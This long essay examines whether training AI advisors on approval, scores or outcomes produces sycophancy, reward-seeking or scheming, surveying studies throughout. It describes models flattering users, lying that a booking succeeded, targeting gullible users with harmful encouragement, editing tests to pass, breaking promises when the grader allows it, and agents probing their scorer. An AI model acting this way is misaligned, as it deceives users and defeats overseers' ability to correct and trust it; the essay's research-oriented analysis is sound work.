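Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks much of this discussion misunderstands reward. In 2022 he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the model wants. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen routines such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since thoughts about the button never led to reward. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would also have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that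 cares about buttons.

Turner argues that a process that selects for reward need not produce a model that seeks reward, since evolution selected for offspring and produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, including finishing the task.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that if a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour choosing actions that way. He thought Turner's version required a reward that matches the task almost perfectly. Thumbs-up clicks are far from that close a match for a café advisor's task, since a cheerful but false answer can earn a click.

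Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not understood how pretraining would affect his argument. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about rewards and AI training before it receives its first reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner considers this an empirical question, and Højmark and colleagues have since tried to measure reward-seeking in language models.

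Turner's view also doesn't support the idea that developers can choose a model's goal by choosing its reward. If he is right, a café advisor trained on clicks might learn a cheerful tone and a few stock questions without learning the goal of pleasing anyone. The developer would still have to find out which habits the training had reinforced.

### What the advisor does when nobody is grading

*The behavioral selection model* is consistent with both views. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a *kludge* (a patchwork of narrower drives and habits suited to the training tasks) can all earn the highest possible score. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference still matters because models that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment.

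The table below applies this to the café advisor.

| Inner goal | Signals that would reinforce it | Likely behaviour once feedback stops |
|---|---|---|
| The user's real interest | Far-sighted approval from an overseer who notices flattery and pressure; hindsight feedback when he can see what he missed; imitation of conscientious advisers | Still warns him about the café, even if he dislikes hearing it |
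| The user's approval | Immediate approval above all; hindsight feedback if he ends up happy; imitation of advisers who flatter | Goes on pleasing him, since he is still there to please |
| The grader's score | Any signal that gives a score | Hard to predict; may act as if the conversation could still be part of training |
| The measured result, such as profit | Outcome feedback; far-sighted approval from an overseer who thinks mainly about profit | Keeps pushing for profit, perhaps by methods that never came up in training |
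| Something unrelated to all of these | Any signal, if the model understands its training and expects a good record to help it later | Gives good advice while that is useful, and seeks power when it expects to succeed |

An advisor could hold several of these goals at once, or different ones in different settings. The table also leaves out the possibility that an advisor has no goals, only habits. Such an advisor would probably answer familiar questions much as before, but we could predict little about how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

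The third row may be the most relevant to current systems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. It describes models with such a drive as notably safer than classic schemers in many ways.

### Preferences in mazes

Games like the one with the keys and boxes show that correct feedback can teach the wrong goal, but they don't help predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

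Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Twelve trained on one kind of object each, and the other 96 trained on one kind and then on a second, with three million steps of practice at each stage. The researchers then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, often of kinds it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times.

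Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent based on some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, which usually depended more on shape than on colour.

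Early training also left lasting preferences. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and the agent learns about all features equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent next trains on a black cross, it already values that object at 2, so training adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross. Red keeps its value of 2. Given a red ring and a black ring, the agent will tend to prefer the red one, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching something black. If the two stages come in the opposite order, it will prefer the black ring.

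In the full model, the agent can also learn some features faster than others and confuse similar ones. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of those with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small share of the differences between agents.

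If the same held for advisors, a developer who trained a model on users' ratings and then switched to a better signal might not remove all of the model's desire to please. The mazes are weak evidence for this. Each agent was a small vision network trained from scratch with one algorithm in one run, and reaching red objects consistently does not prove that an agent plans or represents a goal. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many human concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, which its goals could draw on. The main uncertainty in *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, the research agenda that grew out of this work, is whether the approach will scale to language models.

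*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) offers some closer evidence, from language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. The reward was accurate, but the models learned to favour that position, even on kinds of questions that were not in their training. So a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule too, though preferring option A is very different from having a plan.

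### Would short-term training lead to long-term goals?

Developers who cannot wait years for results may train an advisor on feedback that arrives within days and hope it also does well over longer periods. Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated online what such an advisor would end up pursuing.

Christiano thought an advisor might learn to seek good evaluations over periods much longer than any in its training. If training works for tasks that last from a second to a month, it already covers tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of more than a million, and two years is only 24 times as long as a month. An advisor that had learned to make its clients look successful after a month might then try to make them look successful after two years. Each evaluation would be positive whether or not the clients were better off.

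Ngo replied that lengthening a task often makes it a different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over a year, so training on the short version would not clearly specify a goal for the long one. He expected models to learn a general motivation to follow instructions and to apply it to longer tasks. A model sees and responds to instructions, but it may not have a concept of reward for much of its training. The model would also be bad at fooling people early in training, when its main motivations were forming.

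Christiano answered that a model could just as naturally learn "do what the person giving the instructions would rate highly" as "follow instructions", and that the first earns more reward whenever the two conflict. He thought models were already responding to quirks in how people label data.

They also disagreed about the checks developers make after training. Ngo pointed out that society can put far more effort into judging a deployed system than into scoring one training example, with perhaps thousands of researchers studying the system's effects for years. A model never trained on those evaluations would have had little chance to learn to game them, so they should reveal whether it was doing what people wanted. Christiano expected the gap between training feedback and later evaluations to close, because developers would look for training methods that did well on those evaluations. For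 instance, he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, or to train a model to predict the later evaluations' results.

By the end, Ngo and Christiano had narrowed their disagreement but not settled it. Ngo found Christiano's version more plausible than he had at first, but he still doubted that slow trial and error over years could shape a model's motives much. Christiano accepted that training might produce a model that is simply helpful. He said he often argued that the odds of a good outcome, if people really tried, were at least 25% or 50%, and was equally happy to argue that they were no better than 50% or 75%. He worried more that developers could not test which methods generalise well, because a model seeking good evaluations would also look good over long periods.

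### How a signal can still change the odds

The best reply to this argument is that a developer doesn't need certainty, because feedback may make some goals much more likely than others even if it doesn't settle which one the model has. *The behavioral selection model* compares training to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the starting odds between hypotheses. In training, the starting odds depend on factors such as how simple a goal is to represent and which concepts the model already has. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, current AIs understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not directly give people the goal of spreading their genes, because people had no such concept.

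The café example gives a rough idea of how much the signal might matter. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of starting with the user's interest as its goal, a 45% chance of wanting his approval and a 10% chance of being a schemer. The first gives the candid warning, the second gives cheerful encouragement, and the schemer gives whichever reply scores higher. As before, users rate the warning 6 and the encouragement 9, while the careful overseer scores them 8 and 3. If training weights each goal by $e^r$, as it weighted each reply in the first café example, the chances become:

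| Inner goal | At the start | After immediate approval | After far-sighted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's real interest | 45% | 4% | 81% |
| The user's approval | 45% | 79% | under 1% |
| An unrelated goal, pursued by scheming | 10% | 17% | 18% |

The starting chances are invented, and real training adjusts a network's weights instead of choosing from a list of finished goals. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The choice of signal strongly affects whether the advisor is a saint or a sycophant, because the two behave differently in training. It barely changes the chance of a schemer, because a schemer always gets the best score available.

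To make schemers less likely, developers would have to make scheming reduce a model's score in training. If the extra planning lowered a schemer's rating by one point, the chance of getting a schemer would fall to between 7% and 8%, whether the model was trained on approval or on results. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure to leave less room for such planning. He also recommends training on shorter tasks, and searching for long-range goals and penalising them before a model understands its situation well enough to hide them.

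## Does training on approval stop at flattery?

Companies have trained chatbots on people's ratings for years, so there is more evidence about approval than about any other training signal. Flattery is the mildest behavior this training has produced. The more serious worry is that a model rewarded for approval will learn to deceive the people who rate it, or to pick out those who are easiest to fool.

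### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user said he liked it, and more negative feedback when he said he didn't. When the user asked "Are you sure?" about a correct answer, they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

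Those models are long out of date, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause of the sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model then used the features to predict which reply people had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, though no single feature changed a reply's chances of being picked by more than about 6%. When the researchers optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

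Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each reply agreed with it. In all three sets of human preferences they used, the preferred and rejected replies most often agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, people preferred it about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries, the figure was only about 52%.

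Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But in Chatbot Arena it was especially strong when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. People bring advisors many moral and personal claims, such as that they were right to stop speaking to a brother.

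A 59% preference sounds too weak to cause much trouble, but training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief, and let $c$ again be the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Ideal training changes the chance by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

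where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/c}$ over the replies that agree, $m_0$ is its average over the replies that don't, and $Z$ is its average over all replies. Sycophancy increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement 59% of the time and care about nothing else. In the standard model of such choices, agreement then adds $\ln(0.59/0.41)$, or about 0.36, to the reward. With $c$ at 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 38%. If the raters' preference stays the same but optimisation is stronger, the rate reaches 73% with $c$ at 0.2 and 94% with $c$ at 0.1.

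Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training amplifies agreement less when the model is already confident. If it starts out agreeing with the false belief 1% of the time, training with $c$ at 0.2 raises that only to about 6%. This gives little reassurance about advisors, because a model is likely to be less sure whether a user should leave his job than whether his arithmetic is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model had before training, and the developer would need some way to recognise false beliefs to apply it.

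Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI graders reward a small model for values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because graders were likely to confuse them with agreement. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the grading instructions played those values down. The effect was modest, and rewarding values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

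The advisor's knowledge of the user matters more. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Remembering users may help an advisor give better advice, but it also gives the advisor more information about what they would like to hear.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of approval training going wrong in a product. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

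OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. It drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, comparisons between replies and patterns of use. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts those clicks. The testers' unease was more informative because they were considering something other than whether users liked the replies.

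The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. It restored the old version over the next day or so. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. These changes make someone more likely to notice a sycophantic model before release, but they don't remove the incentive that produces one.

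This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It shows that approval training can cause trouble in a product that had 500 million weekly users by the company's count, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks.

### Models that became more convincing

Flattery is fairly easy to notice, but an advisor that has learned to make wrong answers look right is harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such an advisor.

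They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on the general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, giving the readers three minutes for each answer and the students ten.

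| Task and reward | Rise in answers people accepted | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate than before. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

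This study was influential, but a later check of its code has weakened its evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passages. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to sound right, because it lacked the text it needed to learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers.

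Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, but with a newer model and with the full passages given to both the model and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting its grader. When they cut the passages again, the new model's accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not retrain the programming model, where the same kind of cut had removed part of the problem in roughly a third of cases. They also did not repeat the human study, so people might still find the better-trained model's remaining mistakes more convincing.

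The critics call these faults bugs that a developer would fix, and they are right about reading comprehension, where a developer could show the grader the whole story. Advice is harder, because when a user asks whether his café will survive, nobody can show the grader an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The flawed experiment may therefore be better evidence about advice than about the task it was meant to study.

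### Models that singled out the gullible

Carroll, one of those critics, accepts that optimising for feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. He had already helped lead a study of a riskier kind of training, in which the model's users rate its responses themselves. It is riskier because users typically reveal much more about themselves to the model than paid raters do.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the new version in the next round.

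In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who talked about temptations such as drugs or theft rated the model highly if it encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

In these experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about drugs. The researchers therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. A variant that did not describe gameable users as gullible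 gave similar results.

It helps little that such users are rare, because training finds the best reply to each prompt separately. If something in the prompt shows that this user will reward encouragement, the other 98% of users don't affect which reply scores best with him, only how often the model trains on people like him.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about success in the booking task, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those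 tests might have released them. Models that had received safety data sometimes scored better while still manipulating people.

The users were simulated, and the researchers admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful advice, which seems likely enough. But gullibility may be harder to detect in a real user than in a background description, and real ratings are noisier. The study shows that a model can learn to identify such users when the clues are there, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a product.

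*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports that approval training can also lead an assistant to do very little of its task. A very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, shopped for a user each simulated day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a second model judged the user had liked, based on his reactions. In three of five runs, the first night's training data included one to three failed attempts after which the user had politely thanked the assistant and given up. In those runs, the assistant almost stopped buying anything and scored 0 to 3 out of 100 on its exams. When it trained on true outcomes instead, its score rose from 13 to about 62.

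Kongsilp then built a better system for interpreting reactions, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs now did well for two weeks, then got worse because clear verdicts were too scarce to learn from. In a separate customer-service test, the system interpreted people correctly, but 80% of the examples the assistant learned from were failures. The customers had sincerely thanked the assistant because they couldn't see that the job hadn't been done. So a developer can interpret approval perfectly and still train a bad advisor if the people who approve don't know what happened.

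### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

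Researchers had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They set up one version to be about as sycophantic as commercial models and another to be less so. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In a similar experiment, 804 people read about invented disputes, and the effects on their judgement were larger. One possible reason for these effects is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

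Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who got no advice. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

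The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest in shares. With no advice, the cautious one chooses $30 and the bold one $70, a gap of $40. After talking to an ordinary chatbot, they choose $34 and $66, a gap of $32. With a more sycophantic chatbot, the gap is $36. Sycophancy has made the advice worse, but the gap is still smaller than with no advice. Cheng and colleagues compared more sycophancy with less and had no group without AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the same kind of comparison, they also found that extra sycophancy did harm. It weakened the convergence, though not enough to leave people further apart than they would have been with no advice.

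The decisions also differed. A chatbot discussing an investment can add facts the user had not considered, even if it presents them in a flattering way. In a quarrel, it gets only the user's side of the story, and he most needs to consider the side he left out. In the Reddit disputes, other people had also already judged the user to be wrong, so validation was especially likely to mislead him. An advisor could therefore help the average user with investments but harm him in personal disputes.

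People may also correct for flattery. Suppose half of all plans are good, and an advisor endorses 80% of the good ones but also 50% of the bad ones. A user who knows this should raise his estimate that his plan is good from 50% to only about 62% when the advisor endorses it, and lower it to 29% when the advisor objects. If he wrongly thinks the advisor endorses only 20% of bad plans, an endorsement will make him 80% sure that his plan is good. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation, which fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly benefited more.

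Some users test for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about ChatGPT and found people giving it deliberately bad business ideas, posing as someone else, or checking its answers against another model. But people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it. Others in the same discussions, including some who were isolated or coping with trauma, sought out the affirmation, and these users are the most like the 2% in the simulations.

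The studies also seem to disagree about what people like, which matters because training on approval gives people more of what they like. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of validation that commercial models already give them, and dislike much less or much more. In that case, training on average ratings would limit flattery, but an advisor that adapts to each user could still heavily flatter someone who wants an unusual amount of praise.

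### How far an advisor could move people

An advisor can gain approval by changing what the user believes as well as by agreeing with him. The danger depends partly on how persuasive AI can be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did. It was also almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

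Slow, hidden influence seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

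This is reassuring about an advisor that gradually shifts its users' politics in the background. It is less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks whether to sign a lease has invited the advisor to make a case, and one conversation may be enough to persuade them. However, these experiments measure how well AI can persuade when it tries, not whether training on approval would lead it to try.

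### A goal of being approved of, or only a habit

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that the word "sycophancy" suggests a motive, because it means fawning on someone to gain their favour. The usual tests measure only whether a model's answers move towards the user's. They would call this shift "agreeableness bias" unless someone has studied how people perceive the behaviour.

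Most of the evidence is consistent with a learned habit. Shapira and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. The shopping assistant that stopped buying was repeating behavior that had earned thanks, and it would be odd to say it was scheming to be thanked.

Williams and colleagues' models are the most likely to have learned more than flattery, because they treated different users differently and their harmful behaviour often carried over to other settings. When the filter blocked lies about bookings, the model also learned another way to avoid a bad rating, because training rewarded whichever replies still got past the filter and pleased users. But a model with no goal could have ended up behaving the same way by learning a separate habit for each kind of user.

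The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified encouraging a harmful plan as good for the user, and it often treated manipulating him as acceptable for his supposed benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive explicitly. This seems to be evidence against a goal of winning approval, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers.

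To tell whether an advisor has a goal of winning approval or only a habit of agreeing, an experimenter has to separate approval from agreement. Sharma and colleagues partly did this by having users say they disliked a text. The assistants became more critical, so they had learned more than to praise everything, but by criticizing the text they were also agreeing with the user. A stronger test needs a user who gives high ratings to those who contradict him, and no one like him can have appeared in training. The three kinds of advisor below should then behave differently.

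| The user and his plan | Habit of agreeing | Goal of winning his approval | Goal of serving his interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes agreement, has a bad plan | Encourages him | Encourages him | Warns him |
| Likes contradiction, has a bad plan | Encourages him | Warns him | Warns him |
| Likes contradiction, has a good plan | Encourages him | Finds fault | Encourages him |

The last row is the most revealing, since only an advisor that wants his approval has a reason to criticise a good plan. The advisor should learn about his taste from his past ratings, and he should ask it for an honest opinion. Otherwise it might criticise the plan because it thinks he asked for criticism. The experimenter would also have to check that the model can predict his ratings, and run the same test on a copy from before the approval training. None of the studies described here ran this test. Højmark and colleagues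 did use a related idea, changing what a model believes about its grader, to look for reward-seeking in a training run of OpenAI's o3.

A second test could give the advisor a tool for gaining approval in a way that training never rewarded, such as deleting bad ratings or choosing which users rate it. An advisor that had learned only a habit of agreeing would have no reason to use the tool.

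## Does training on results create goals that reach beyond the task?

In most current training, a good outcome means that a model's code passed a test or its answer matched the correct one, which a grader can check in seconds. For an advisor, the outcome would be what happened to someone who took its advice. Researchers have plenty of evidence about models trained to pass tests but very little about advisors trained on what happened to people. The fear in both cases is that a model rewarded for a result will adopt that result as a goal in itself, and will pursue it by methods or over periods that its training never covered.

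### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Good tests can't distinguish a model that aims to write working code from one that aims to satisfy its grader, called a reward-seeker. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research told the two aims apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers used further training to give the model a belief about what the grader prefers, rather than just stating the preference in the prompt. A capable model may not believe such a statement, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The researchers saw GPT-5.5 do this. For the training, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards a particular style of code. The researchers trained the model they were testing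 on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might simply copy that behaviour.

One set of documents is not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. It may infer that users like them too, and write more of them to help users. Early versions of the experiment had this problem. The final version uses two copies of the model and gives each copy two sets of documents. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and that users want ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

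$$R_1 - R_2$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that always follows users scores −100, and one that ignores both scores about zero. Other comparisons used OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law instead of users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think they trained this version too weakly to overcome the original model's tendencies.

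They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less across checkpoints, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever was in the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

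### Promises kept for the grader

Coding style matters little, so the researchers also looked at honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and it can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It then has to break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
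|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in the first row did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise. The gap also widened during training on another task, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

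The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat. In training by Redwood Research, gpt-oss-120b had learned to pass coding problems by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the original model shifted an average of 33 points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, while the cheating model shifted 86. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating model had apparently learned something broader than a few ways to cheat. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, where similar training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

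These experiments weaken one argument for judging advice by its results, which is that an advisor can't raise a café's profits by flattering the user, as it can a user's rating. Someone still has to collect the café's accounts and turn them into a score, and an advisor trained on that score may learn to seek the approval of whoever or whatever produces it.

An advisor that wants a high score differs from one that wants the café to make money, but as long as someone records the profits accurately, both may pressure the owner to increase them. An AI that wants to score well may also be interested in the grader itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation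 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had no matching run trained on people's ratings, so the results don't show that training on tests encourages reward-seeking more than training on ratings does. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer.

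### Does cheating on tests lead to worse behaviour elsewhere?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in the company's own coding environments, once they had learned to reward-hack there, also became misaligned on tests unrelated to those tasks. This is closer to the fear about outcome training, because what the models learned affected their behavior beyond the task.

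Because outsiders could not examine Anthropic's models or training environments, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their attempt. The researchers built three loopholes into a set of programming problems. For some models, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. Other models were trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes before reinforcement learning began.

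All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs where the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents alone, only the two Olmo models, from a fully open model family, did so. Broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. The smaller Olmo model would frame a colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. Averaged with the other misalignment tests, most of which had low rates, this gave overall scores of 12.8% and 10%. When the prompt described the loopholes, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, but its misalignment barely increased. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, it cheated and its misalignment score fell. So the same starting model that moved strongly towards the grader in Højmark and colleagues' study did not reliably become malicious when it learned to cheat.

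Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. In the runs that used synthetic documents, the larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned when it had been able to cheat. The smaller model's results were less clear, partly because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. This suggests that the danger comes more from rewarding a model for cheating on tests than from rewarding it for passing them. An advisor trained on honestly measured profits might not become misaligned in this way, although its developer would have to be confident that the measurement had no loopholes. The synthetic documents also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may come from what the models read about cheating.

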